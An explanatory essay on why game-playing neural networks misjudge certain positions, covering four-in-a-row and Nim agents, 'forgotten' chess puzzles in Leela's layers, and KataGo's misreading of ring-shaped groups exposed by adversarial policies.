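Here fᵢ(s) is the number of times pattern i occurs in position s, and wᵢ is its weight. The patterns include three in a row, two connected pieces and two unconnected pieces that could still become part of a four. There is also a term for being near the centre of the board.

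The model uses this evaluation in a search. It repeatedly extends the line of play that currently looks best for both sides and drops branches that look poor. It also adds random noise to the evaluation and, before each move, ignores some patterns at random to imitate lapses of attention. The researchers fitted the weights and other settings to each participant's moves. In games between people, the model predicted 40.8% of the moves not used in the fitting. The researchers compared it with 22 alternatives and found that the patterns, the search and the lapses of attention were all necessary to predict people's choices.

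The fitted weights describe how people judge positions, which may differ from how good the positions are. Van Opheusden and colleagues measured the difference by correlating each participant's evaluation with the exact value of positions. In the first session of their laboratory experiment on learning, the average correlation was only 0.53, and it did not rise with practice. Participants still improved. The researchers attribute a gain of 36 rating points to deeper search, a gain of 46 to overlooking fewer patterns, and a loss of about 7 to changes in the evaluation.

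Lin and colleagues combined this kind of evaluation with both the policy and the value output of their network. The evaluation included two-in-a-row and unconnected two-in-a-row, and puzzle accuracy improved by 13%. The paper does not specify whether this means percentage points or a relative improvement. If it means percentage points, the agents went from solving 55% of the puzzles to 68%, or about 12 more puzzles. If it means a relative improvement, they reached 62%, or six or seven more.

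*Limitations in Planning Ability in AlphaZero* (2024), a later version by the same authors under almost the same title, appeared at a workshop of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Its abstract gives a failure rate of 93% and an improvement of 15%. The rise in the failure rate from the earlier 45% is unexplained. Harder puzzles, different agents or a shorter search could each account for it, and each would imply something different about what the network has learned. Even if the 15% means percentage points, agents with the added features still failed 78% of the puzzles.

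### How a missing concept could lead to defensive play

A "three" is a line of four squares with three pieces of one colour and one empty square, and a "two" is one with two pieces of one colour and two empty squares. A player who has a three will win on the next move unless the opponent blocks it, so blocking is correct unless the blocking player can win at once. An agent that defends too much must be blocking earlier, when the opponent has only a two.

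In an invented example, the opponent has one two and the agent has none. The agent can either block it or win against any defence by placing a piece that makes three twos of its own. The agent's evaluation adds 1 for each of its own threes, subtracts 1 for each of the opponent's and ignores twos. The agent looks ahead one move and one reply, and a reply can change only one line.

After the block, the opponent has no two to extend, so the score stays at 0. After the attacking move, the opponent can turn its two into a three, and the score falls to −1. The block saves the agent a point and the attack earns nothing, so the agent blocks. An evaluation that also counts 0.5 for each two reverses the choice:

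| Player's move | Position after the opponent's reply | Score from threes | Score from threes and twos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Opponent has a new two | 0 | −0.5 |
| Attack | Player has three twos, opponent has a three | −1 | +0.5 |

In this example, the search chooses a defensive move because the agent's evaluation of the position after the attack is too low.

But the result depends on where the search stops. If the agent looks one move further, it can block the opponent's three, so both choices score 0 and the preference for defence disappears. The preference also disappears if the agent does not look ahead at all, because neither move creates a three. An evaluation that leaves out twos leaves out both players' twos, so it misses dangers as well as opportunities. It favours defence here only because the search ends just after the opponent's move. AlphaZero's tree search averages over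 positions at many depths, with either side to move, so lacking a concept of two-in-a-row would not necessarily make it defensive.

### Did the missing concept cause the failures?

Lin and colleagues' probes are weak evidence that the network lacks the concept, because their text and caption conflict and a probe can miss information in the network. Two-in-a-row is also an awkward target for a probe that predicts whether a pattern is present, because almost every position contains one once the board has filled up a little. Predicting the number or location of these patterns would be a better test.

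The network may also have little need for the concept. A two becomes a three after one more move, and the tree search plays out such moves before it applies the value head. An agent that always searches could therefore play adequately with an evaluation that only detects threes, at least in ordinary games. In that case the network would lack the concept, but this would explain few of the failures.

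The gain from the added features also has several possible explanations. Lin and colleagues added a whole evaluation to both outputs, so the improvement could come from better value estimates, better suggestions by the policy head, or averaging two imperfect judgments whose errors differ. A useful control would add an evaluation of the same form that contained only threes, which the network already represents. If that helped as much, the gain would not be due to the twos.

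The choice of puzzles makes the gain even harder to interpret. The player to move has a forced win in every puzzle, so any change that makes the agent more aggressive is likely to help, whether or not it supplies a concept the network lacked. The test needs a second set of positions in which attacking loses and a quiet block holds. An agent that understood twos better should improve on both sets, because it would also see the opponent's attacks coming, while one that had only become more aggressive should improve on the first set and get worse on the second.

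Nobody has measured how heavily these agents weigh defence, but van Opheusden and colleagues' work provides the tools to do so. One variant of their model multiplies the weights of the opponent's patterns by a separate factor, and they used such a factor in the computer opponents that their participants faced. Fitting this variant to AlphaZero's moves would show whether the agents respond more strongly to the opponent's patterns than to their own. Because that fit would describe only the agents' moves, testing the value estimate would require comparing the value head's output with the exact value, which the researchers calculated for the positions in their own experiments, and checking whether the estimate is too low where the player to move has several twos.

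There is some evidence that people lean the other way. Zhang, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *People use fast, goal-directed simulation to reason about novel games*, model how a beginner chooses moves in games where the aim is to get a certain number of pieces in a row. Their model scores a move as

V = 2^(1−d) + 2^(n₁) + 2^(n₂)

where d is the distance from the centre of the board on a scale from 0 to 1, and n₁ is the longest row that the move makes. The last term rewards blocking: n₂ is the longest row that the move keeps the opponent from making, minus 0.5. In a game won by four in a row, making three contributes 2³ = 8 points to the score, and stopping the opponent from making three contributes 2^2.5, or about 5.7. Making two contributes 4. The model drops the deduction when the block prevents an immediate loss, so it discounts only the early blocks, the kind an overly defensive player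 would make too often.

Zhang and colleagues assumed the deduction of 0.5 based on a 1993 study by Crowley and Siegler, and did not estimate it from their own data. Their 484 participants judged how fair or how much fun 121 games would be. The model predicted the fairness judgments well, but these judgments are only indirect evidence about how people choose between attack and defence.

Even if people do favour attack, their preference could be as mistaken as the agents' preference for defence. Attacking may work for a player who searches only a few moves ahead, because the opponent has to find the right answer each time, but it could lose against a strong opponent. Determining whether the agents defend too much therefore requires the exact value of the positions, not a comparison with people.

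### Nim and the problem of parity

The clearest case of an AlphaZero agent failing to learn a concept comes from Nim, a game without attack or defence in the usual sense. In *Impartial Games*, Bei Zhou and Søren Riis trained agents to play it. Nim starts with several heaps of counters. Each turn, a player removes one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

A simple rule gives the exact value of every position. Write the size of each heap in binary and count the ones in each column. If every column has an even number of ones, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise the player to move can win, by making every column even. The smallest game that Zhou and Riis studied starts with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9:

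| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The first and last columns are odd, so the first player can win. Taking the whole heap of nine leaves column totals of 0, 2, 2 and 4, which are all even.

Parity, which is whether a number is even or odd, is hard for neural networks to learn from examples. In chess, someone who can see only half the board still has a better than 50% chance of guessing who is winning, because an extra queen usually helps wherever the other pieces stand. A network can start from rough correlations like this and refine them, but parity doesn't provide any. If each digit in a column is equally likely to be 0 or 1, then even when all but one of the digits are known, the number of 1s is equally likely to be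 even or odd. A feature that uses only part of the column is therefore useless on its own, and training doesn't reward the network for a nearly correct solution.

Self-play adds a second difficulty, because the value head learns from the results of games between players who make mistakes. Zhou and Riis cite their own earlier finding that even a modest share of wrong labels can leave a network no better than chance at computing the parity of moderately long strings of digits. An agent that cannot judge positions plays badly, and its bad games produce wrong labels that keep it from learning to judge positions.

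Zhou and Riis trained agents on boards with five, six and seven heaps, adding a heap of 11 and then one of 13 to the starting position above. During training and testing, the agents ran 50, 60 and 100 simulations per move respectively. The researchers counted a value estimate as correct if it was positive in a won position and negative in a lost one. They checked every position of the smallest game and 10,000 random positions of each of the others. The third column of this table follows from the rule for Nim and is not one of their results:

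| Heaps | Possible positions | Won for the player to move | Value estimates with the correct sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90.0% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 92.5% | Over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 93.6% | About 50% |

The results get much worse as the board grows, although even the largest of these games is tiny compared with chess. The policy head also declined. It found the best move far more often than random choice would on five heaps, but hardly more often on seven. The six-heap agent's rating, measured against its earlier versions, still rose during training.

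On five heaps, a value head that predicted a win everywhere would also be right 90% of the time, so the network's 90% accuracy does not by itself show how much of the rule it learned. The largest heap can have ten sizes, from 0 to 9, and for any contents of the four smaller heaps, exactly one of those sizes makes every column even. One position in ten is therefore lost.

The result on seven heaps is easier to interpret. In self-play the eventual winner and loser alternate moves, so about half the training positions are labelled as wins and half as losses. A value head that finds no pattern in these labels settles near 0, and the sign of its estimate is then random. Zhou and Riis saw this with seven heaps, where the value head gave a value close to 0 to the position after each possible move from the start.

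Some errors on smaller boards were far more confident. With heaps of 1, 3, 3, 5, 4 and 10, the only winning move is to take all ten counters from the last heap. Taking nine has an exact value of −1, but the value head gave it 0.62. A search of 1,024 simulations gave the winning move less than 1% of its visits. The winning move's share rose to 54% after 65,536 simulations and 99% after about 4 million.

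In another position, with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, even 4 million simulations did not help. The policy head gave a probability of 97.4% to taking eight counters from the heap of nine, which loses. The only winning move is to take seven. The value head correctly rated the losing move at −0.99, but the search still visited the winning move only about nine times. If the value head had rated the winning move highly on the first visit, the search formula would have sent many more simulations there, so the value head probably underrated that move too.

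Zhou and Riis ran two control experiments to check whether parity was the cause. In the first, they replaced the network with lookup tables that store a separate policy and value for each position, so no generalisation was needed. On five heaps, the policy table was about twice as accurate as the policy head, but the value table was hardly more accurate than the value head. The experiment supports their explanation for the choice of moves, but provides little evidence about value estimates on this small board.

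The second control changed the rules so that one player could take counters only from the first, third and fifth heaps, and the other only from the second and fourth. The best strategy is then to remove one counter at a time, and the player with more counters wins, so parity no longer matters. With the same network and board encoding, the policy head learned this strategy within ten rounds of training. A fault in the program or the encoding is therefore unlikely to explain the failure at ordinary Nim, although the evidence again concerns moves rather than value estimates.

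Other networks might do better. Zhou and Riis used one that processes the heaps in order, even though the order has no effect on who wins, and they suggest testing designs that ignore it. They present their work as a diagnosis of the difficulty, not as proof that AlphaZero's method can never master Nim.

The Nim results do not make Lin and colleagues' explanation much more likely. Two-in-a-row is a small local pattern, and having more twos than the opponent generally helps a player. A network can therefore learn the pattern from rough correlations, which it cannot do with parity, and a network that already recognises threes has most of what it needs to recognise twos. If the four-in-a-row agents really lack the concept, the cause is probably the positions they trained on or how much they rely on search. The errors also differ, because the value head's estimates on the largest Nim board collapsed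 towards 0 without favouring any type of position, whereas a defensive bias would have to push them in one direction.

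## The view that a learned preference for safety overrides the right move

The four-in-a-row agents may defend too much because their network lacks a concept. A network could also defend too much because it finds the attacking move and then drops it for a safer one. Elias Sandmann, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek argue in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (August 2025, since revised) that this happens in Leela's chess network. Most of their evidence is about move choice, but they also measured the value head, which usually rates the position after the winning move highly. If the network does lean towards safety, the fault therefore lies mainly in how it ranks moves.

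### Evidence that the network looks ahead

A network can reject a winning line only if it has found that line. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) present evidence that Leela's network finds such lines without a tree search. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with one winning move and a recorded line of best play. They discarded the puzzles that a smaller version of Leela could solve, because simple rules of thumb might be enough for those. They also discarded those that the full network got wrong, which left about 22,500.

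The researchers then added, removed or moved a piece in each position so that the full network chose a different move but the smaller network's output barely changed. They patched activations from the altered position into the original, one square and layer at a time, and measured the drop in the correct move's log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p. In the middle layers, the largest drop came from patching the square where the player's piece would land on their following turn, two moves later counting both sides. At layer 10, patching that square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among 61 other squares averaged 0.55.

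One attention head in layer 12 appears to carry this information back to the landing square of the first move. When the researchers removed that link, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. They also trained a probe that predicted the player's next move from the activations with 92% accuracy. Jenner and colleagues attribute look-ahead to Leela's "policy and value network" in the abstract of the conference version, but these patching and ablation tests measured only the policy head's output.

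Cruz (2025) extended the tests to longer lines in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. Probes could still detect the seventh move, though with low accuracy. Cruz also found that the network considers alternative lines, and that disturbing the squares of one line often made it choose the other. The results depended heavily on the type of puzzle. The head in layer 12 mattered most in puzzles where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, as happens after a sacrifice. In puzzles where the first three moves land on three different squares, no single attention head had a strong effect. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a different method to break down the network's computation in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, and also reported that the network works on several tactical ideas in parallel.

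*Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (p.b., 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, offers another reading of this evidence. Leela may have memorised patterns spanning several moves, such as an arrangement of pieces that works only if a rook can later reach a certain square. That square would then affect the output even if the network never calculated the moves. To look for signs of calculation, p.b. examined the value head, because a network that has calculated a forced checkmate should be nearly certain of winning. On composed chess problems with only one winning move, the network found the first move slightly more than half the time. Its average win probability on the checkmate problems was about 40% when it found the move and about 30% when it did not, however long the mate took.

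Composed problems are very hard and don't resemble ordinary games, so the network may often have picked the right first move without finding the rest of the line. On Sandmann and colleagues' puzzles, which come from real games, the win probability was 63.0% on solved puzzles and 21.6% on the ones the network got wrong, a much wider gap. Even 63% is far from certainty, so the network probably calculates some lines and guesses others. The dispute matters less for defensive bias, because a network can drop a winning move for a safer one whether it found the move by calculation or pattern recognition.

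### Reading the policy layer by layer

Sandmann and colleagues wanted to know which move the network would choose if it stopped early. Its 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, each have an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes each square separately. Both parts update the running activations h in the same way:

h ← LayerNorm(2.34 h + output of the part)

LayerNorm rescales the numbers to a standard range. To read the policy after a given layer, the researchers set the outputs of all later parts to zero, kept the rescaling steps, and ran the ordinary policy head on the result. This is a version of the "logit lens", a technique first used on language models. It adds no trained parameters. If it did, they would learn to reproduce the final layer's choice, which would hide the disagreements the researchers were looking for.

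They checked that these early policies play meaningful chess by entering them in a tournament against each other. The policy read before the first layer was rated 351. The rating rose quickly to 993 after layer 5, then slowly to 1082 after layer 10. It reached 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 for the full network.

The early policies play much worse than the full network and rank moves very differently. Up to the middle layers, their rank correlation with the final policy is close to zero, so the network mostly reorders its moves in the last few layers. Some of these changes will replace a right move with a wrong one, even though play improves overall.

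### Forgotten puzzles

The researchers call a puzzle forgotten if the correct first move has the highest probability after some earlier layer but not in the final output. They searched the Lichess puzzles with Jenner and colleagues' filters and also required that, once the correct first move had been played, the full network give each of the player's later moves in the line a probability above 50%. The network therefore gets only the first move of these lines wrong.

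They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles. The original filters gave 23,601 solved puzzles, so there was roughly one forgotten puzzle for every 2.7 solved. Forgotten puzzles also occur in four other Leela networks of different sizes and generations.

In one example, White can sacrifice a rook with check and win the opponent's queen. The network instead moves its king one square:

| Policy read after | Rook sacrifice | King move |
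|---|---|---|
| Layer 10 | 82.7% | 0.3% |
| Layer 12 | 80.7% | 6.2% |
| Layer 13 | 50.8% | 30.4% |
| Layer 14 (final output) | 31.6% | 53.0% |

The drop is sometimes smaller. In another puzzle, a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in two ranked just below a pawn move, at 35.99% against 36.12%.

Most of the forgotten solutions are aggressive. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, meaning that the player falls behind the initial material balance at some point in the line. The first move is a check in 76.9% of cases and a capture in 77.9%. In 68.3% of cases, the network replaces that first move with a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check. The line ends in checkmate in 45.6% of the puzzles, and about half of those are mates in two.

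The filters exaggerate the share of sacrifices. Jenner and colleagues found that their filters raised the share of puzzles in which the first two moves land on the same square from 47% to 83%, probably because the smaller network is bad at sacrifices. In a set of 10,000 puzzles that did not go through these filters, which gives a fairer comparison, 57% of forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of solved ones. Sacrifices are therefore overrepresented among the network's failures, but they account for little more than half of them.

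An early layer may also have found the right move by luck. The early layers favour captures, and a weak player who captures whenever possible will solve many puzzles that begin with a capture. The paper's opening example is a mate in two that starts with the queen capturing a piece. That capture was already the top move after layer 0, with a probability of 45.7%, when the network had hardly begun to combine information from different squares.

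Luck is a less likely explanation when the correct move still ranks first in a late layer. It ranked first after layer 13 in 3,781 of the forgotten puzzles (43.7%), and after the attention part of layer 14 in 63.4%. Only the feed-forward part of that last layer remains, so the network drops most of the solutions there.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles and found the same pattern as on solved ones, with somewhat smaller effects. Probes predicted the player's next move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. To find out how often the solution depended on look-ahead, the researchers cut the link in layer 12 and a similar one in layer 13. This displaced the correct move in 32.2% of the 3,781 puzzles, compared with 8.4% when they cut the strongest other link in each of the two heads. The researchers treat such figures as a lower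 bound, because the information can also travel by other routes. Look-ahead therefore contributed to a substantial share of the late solutions, but simpler patterns may have been enough for many of the rest.

### Do the late layers favour safety?

To compare what different layers favour, Sandmann and colleagues calculated how much each layer's policy would change a concept on average. For a concept c, a position s and a layer ℓ,

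Δc(ℓ) = Σ π(m) · [c(s′) − c(s)]

where the sum runs over all legal moves m, π(m) is the probability that the policy read after layer ℓ gives to the move, and s′ is the position after it. They call this number the layer's concept preference. It describes the choice of moves and does not involve the value head.

Suppose a position has two sensible moves. A sacrifice lowers the safety of the player's own king by 30 centipawns, and a quiet move raises it by 10. A layer that gives the sacrifice a probability of 70% has a preference of 0.7 × (−30) + 0.3 × 10 = −18 centipawns for king safety. A layer that gives the sacrifice 20% has a preference of +2 centipawns.

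The researchers took the concepts from Stockfish 8, as McGrath and colleagues had done, and averaged the preferences over 10,000 positions from games between chess programs. The early and middle layers favoured moves that expose the opponent's king or create threats. From about layer 11, the preference for these aggressive moves declined, and the policies increasingly favoured protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. By the final layer, the four preferences had reached similar values.

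This shift does not show that the final policy is too cautious. The policies' rating rises from 1117 to 2268 over the same layers, perhaps partly because the late layers correct reckless attacking in the middle layers. The final policy's preferences for attack and defence are also similar in size, although the researchers warn against comparing the sizes of different concepts because many concepts are zero in a large share of positions.

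One could test whether the policy is too cautious by applying the same formula to the probabilities from a long search. If the final layer's preference for king safety were clearly higher than the search's, the policy would be giving king safety too much weight.

The concepts are also rough measures of safety. Stockfish's terms describe the position immediately after the move, when a sacrifice that leads to checkmate may simply look like a lost piece. The researchers acknowledge that any representation of safety the network has may not match these terms.

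### Steering against safety

If a preference for safety makes the network drop the solutions, weakening it should bring them back. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by steering. For each concept they calculated the direction in which a small change to the activations at a given layer would most increase the final policy's preference for that concept. They averaged this gradient over all 64 squares of 10,000 positions from ordinary play, none of them from the puzzle sets. If g is the average gradient, steering changes the activations of every square to

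h′ = h + α · (average length of h) · g/‖g‖

With α = −0.5, for instance, the network gets a push against the concept that is half as long as a typical activation vector.

They tried twelve values of the steering strength α at every layer on the 10,000 puzzles. To avoid overstating the effect, they chose the best strength on a random half, measured the solve rate on the other half, and repeated this with 200 random splits. The unsteered network solved 88.6%. Steering at layer 13 against concern for the opponent's threats raised this to 92.4%.

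With one fixed setting, α = −0.5 at layer 13, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed and failed 129 it had previously solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the large set of forgotten puzzles, after the researchers removed the few that appeared in both sets. For all four safety-related concepts, the network did better with less weight on safety or more on attack.

The researchers compared these results with 50 random directions, choosing the strength for each in the same way. Three of the four concepts clearly beat the random average at every layer. The fourth, the safety of the player's own king, helped only in the last layers and reached 90.9% at best.

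A random direction is a weak control, because in a space of 768 dimensions it will be nearly at right angles to any direction that has a specific effect on the choice of moves. Other chess concepts are a stronger control, and many of them also improved the solve rate more than random directions did. When the researchers used a procedure to select the best concept, layer and strength together, it selected a safety-related concept in all 200 splits. In 180 of them, the selection was the opponent's threats at layer 13.

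Steering could also work by making the network favour captures, checks and sacrifices regardless of risk. To check this, the researchers measured how well each concept distinguishes these moves from others. Concepts that distinguished them better also tended to steer better, with correlations of 0.37 and 0.45 for two measures of success. Steering with the opponent's threats, the player's own threats or the vulnerability of the opponent's king still worked better than this relationship predicted from the other 27 concepts. Steering with the player's own king safety worked only slightly better than predicted. The evidence is therefore stronger for a preference about threats than for one about king safety.

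As with the four-in-a-row puzzles, nearly every position here rewards attack, so a push towards aggression is likely to help in any case. The setting also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. The published percentages imply that about 280 of the 519 new solutions were to forgotten puzzles. The other 240 or so, nearly half of the gain, were to puzzles where the network had no earlier solution to recover.

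The 129 losses are only about 1.5% of the puzzles the network had solved, so the steered network does not attack indiscriminately. But only a test on positions that call for a quiet move could show whether its judgment has improved.

A second steering result supports the idea of a late override more directly. Steering at layer 2 towards attacks on the opponent's king raised the solve rate to 92.1% and recovered 240 forgotten puzzles. The correct move's probability in the middle layers stayed close to that in the unsteered network, though it should have risen there if steering had helped the network find better solutions. About three quarters of the gain in log odds arose in the last layer. After steering, that layer lowered the correct move's probability in only 32% of these puzzles.

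These experiments do not explain how the last layer lowers the probability of the correct move. No one has identified which parts of the feed-forward computation do this, or shown that those parts respond to danger rather than to something that often accompanies it, such as the loss of material. The steering and ablation tests also cover only one Leela network. The other networks forget puzzles too, but perhaps for different reasons.

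### What the value head shows

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head rates the player's winning chances higher after the correct move than after the policy head's top-ranked move. In the rook sacrifice example, it gives White a 99.5% chance of winning after the sacrifice and 0.9% after the king move.

It may seem, then, that the value head knows the answer while the policy head ignores it. But the value head gives these ratings only when it receives the position after the move, where the win is easier to recognise. The policy head has to choose one move earlier. At that point the value head does not recognise the win either. These are its average estimates for the player to move:

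| Puzzles | Win | Draw | Loss | Win, after the correct move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | 75.6% |
| Solved | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% | 88.6% |

On a scale from −1 to 1, the value estimate averages about −0.15 for forgotten puzzles and 0.48 for solved ones. In the forgotten puzzles, both heads miss the win when given the same position.

Sandmann and colleagues checked how closely they agree. If the network played directly from its policy head, the value of a position should equal the average value of the positions its moves lead to, weighted by the policy:

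V(s) = Σ π(m) · V(s′)

For forgotten puzzles, the right-hand side gives a win probability of 23.0%, close to the value head's 21.6%. More than half of that 23.0% comes from the correct move. The policy head still assigns that move a probability of 16.9% on average, and the value head estimates the chance of winning after it at about 76%. The value estimate is therefore roughly right for a player who samples moves from the policy head's probabilities.

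Leela's training games, however, use search, which in these positions would put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. Multiplying this by the value head's average win probability after the move, 75.6%, gives about 70%. This figure is rough because it multiplies two averages and leaves out all other moves, but it suggests that the 21.6% estimate is much too low as a forecast of the agent's own games. The estimate is even further from the exact value, since the position is won. The same calculation for solved puzzles gives about 84%, compared with an estimate of 63.0%, so the value head underrates positions with a hidden winning move even when the policy head finds that move.

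This error does not seem to come from an excessive weight on safety. A value head that overrated material or a sheltered king should also underrate the position after the sacrifice, when the player has given up material and the attack is under way. The actual estimate rises sharply at that point. It remains below certainty, and lower than on solved puzzles, so a mild bias toward safety is possible, but the forgotten positions may just be harder to judge.

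The choice of puzzles also limits what the 21.6% can show. The researchers selected these positions because the policy head fails on them, and the value head shares the same body, so low value estimates are expected. A test for feature bias in the value head would have to compare its estimates with the results across all positions that offer a sacrifice, whether or not the sacrifice works.

Two further measurements would help to locate the problem. The first is to read the value head after each layer, as the researchers did with the policy head. If the estimate were high after layer 13 and fell in layer 14, the last layer would be suppressing the win for both heads. The second is to record the value estimate during steering. If steering restored the correct move but left the estimate at about 21.6%, the preference for safety would affect only the ranking of moves.

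### Training targets and search

The policy head learns to match the search, so forgetting would be the expected result of training if the search itself favoured quiet moves in these positions. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the self-play search on every puzzle with the settings that had produced the network's training data. The correct move received the most visits in 99.4% of forgotten puzzles. The network would have learned to play the solution if these positions had come up in training, but the researchers think the positions most likely never did.

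The search found the solutions with a median of 861 visits per position, but missed them in 49 puzzles. In most of these, the value head rated the position after the correct move as lost, so the search soon stopped exploring it. The error here does come from the value estimate, but these puzzles make up only 0.6% of the set.

The researchers also ran the full engine with its normal playing settings. They compared the ordinary network with one whose policy head read layer 13 instead of the final layer, leaving the value head unchanged. The table shows how often the engine played the correct first move:

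| Positions searched | Forgotten, final layer | Forgotten, layer 13 | Solved, final layer | Solved, layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% | 100% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 99.98% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | over 99.99% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | over 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 100% | 99.97% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 100% | 99.99% |

The 0% and 100% in the first row follow from the definitions of forgotten and solved. Searching eight positions corrects more than half of the errors, and searching about 2,000 corrects nearly all of them. The search depends on the value head to make these corrections, which is further evidence that the value estimates after the sacrifices are mostly sound. So in ordinary engine play, the policy head's error mainly makes the search take longer.

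The policy after layer 13, the next-to-last layer, is closer to the search's probabilities than the final policy is on 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, but on only 7.3% of solved ones. A difference in this direction is inevitable because the researchers sorted the puzzles by whether the final layer got them right.

Combining the forgotten and solved puzzles removes most of this effect. The researchers measured each layer's distance from the search's probabilities by cross-entropy, the loss that the policy head minimises in training. The final layer averages 2.22 on forgotten puzzles and 0.52 on solved ones, while layer 13 averages 1.72 and 1.03. Weighted by the number of puzzles, the averages are about 0.98 for the final layer and 1.21 for layer 13. The final layer therefore brings the policy closer to the search on average, even on puzzles chosen for their difficult tactics. A network that skipped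 it would recover some sacrifices but choose worse moves overall.

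## The view that a shortcut learned in self-play fails on rare positions

Leela's errors on the forgotten puzzles are mostly in its choice of moves, and a short search corrects most of them. Go programs make a mistake that affects the value estimate directly and can persist through millions of simulations. They rate a large ring-shaped group of stones as safe even when the opponent is about to capture it. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the networks evaluate groups with a shortcut that works in almost every game but fails on rings, which are too rare in self-play for training to correct the error.

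### Groups, liberties and eyes

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 × 19. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last one. An eye is an empty point that a group surrounds. A group with two separate eyes is permanently safe, because the opponent cannot fill both with one move.

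Most groups branch like a tree, so following the stones in any direction eventually leads to an end, but some groups form a ring. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, appear in nearly every game. Large rings around a group of enemy stones are much rarer. Wu estimates that they arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, excluding games where the ring is already safe for other reasons.

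### How KataGo misjudges rings

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary learned much as AlphaZero does, except that it played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself. During tree search, it used KataGo's own policy head to predict KataGo's replies. Its training took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

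The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits (simulations) per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human player. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits. But the adversary ranked as a novice on a public server and lost to an author who was new to Go.

The adversary wins by setting up a small group and letting KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, which the adversary then surrounds from outside and captures. In one game that the researchers analysed in detail, KataGo could have saved its ring until move 189 with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an expert player, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

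The researchers also recorded KataGo's value estimates, which typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

Some of that confidence is correct, however. As long as KataGo can still save the ring, it has a won position, so an estimate near 100% agrees with the exact value. In two samples of 25 lost games, the last chance to win came on average 6.4 and 8.4 moves before the capture, so the estimate is usually badly wrong for only a few moves when judged against the exact value. In some games the error lasts much longer. One of Pelrine's opponents could no longer save its ring by move 189 and resigned at move 237, and *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, describes KataGo remaining confident many moves after it has irreversibly lost.

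Wang and colleagues tested the value estimate more directly, using pairs of almost identical positions. They took a position with a doomed ring and broke the ring by changing the colour of one stone. This changed the score by at most one point and did not affect the best moves or any group's liberties or prospects of survival. Yet many versions of KataGo's network, evaluating the positions without search, gave them very different values. Since the two positions differ in little except the ring, a correlated feature is unlikely to explain the gap.

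Search helps, but less than it does with Leela's sacrifices. The researchers chose ten positions in which KataGo had its last chance to win and had played a losing move at 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight. In five positions from games against a stronger KataGo, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits. These tests measured moves rather than value estimates, but such failures would be expected if the value head overrates the ring in nearly every position the search examines.

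### Wu's hypothesis

KataGo's network is convolutional, so in each layer every point on the board combines information from itself and the eight points around it. Information therefore takes many layers to cross the board. Wu compares this to a game of telephone, in which each player can only whisper to a neighbour.

Under this constraint, a natural way to judge a group is to pass liberty counts from stone to stone. Suppose a stone has one liberty of its own. It receives a count of 3 from its eastern neighbour, for the liberties further east, and a count of 1 from its western neighbour, for the liberty further west. It passes a count of 4 to the west and 2 to the east. Adding both incoming counts to its own liberty gives 5, the correct total for the group. The method works on any branching shape because there is only one path from each liberty to a given stone.

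Information about liberties travels around a ring of stones and returns to its starting point. Unless that information identifies which liberties it includes, the network cannot distinguish liberties it has already counted from new ones.

In an invented example, Black has a ring of 20 stones with three liberties, all on the outside and each touching a different stone. White's group inside the ring has two eyes, so Black cannot capture it. The table shows the count at a stone that has no liberty of its own, assuming that the stone opposite has none either. For comparison, it shows the count near the middle of a straight row of 20 stones that also has three liberties:

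| Steps of passing | Count on the row | Count on the ring |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 20 | 3 | 6 |
| 30 | 3 | 9 |
| 40 | 3 | 12 |

After 10 steps, the reports from the two sides have covered the whole ring and the count is correct. The count then rises by 3 every 10 steps. On the row, the reports stop at the ends and the count stays at 3.

Suppose Black can save the ring only by capturing a white group with five liberties, none of them shared with the ring. Black moves first but needs five moves to capture the group, while White needs only three to capture the ring, so White wins the race. Black would win if the ring had six liberties, so a network that evaluates it as having six would give Black a high value estimate in a lost position.

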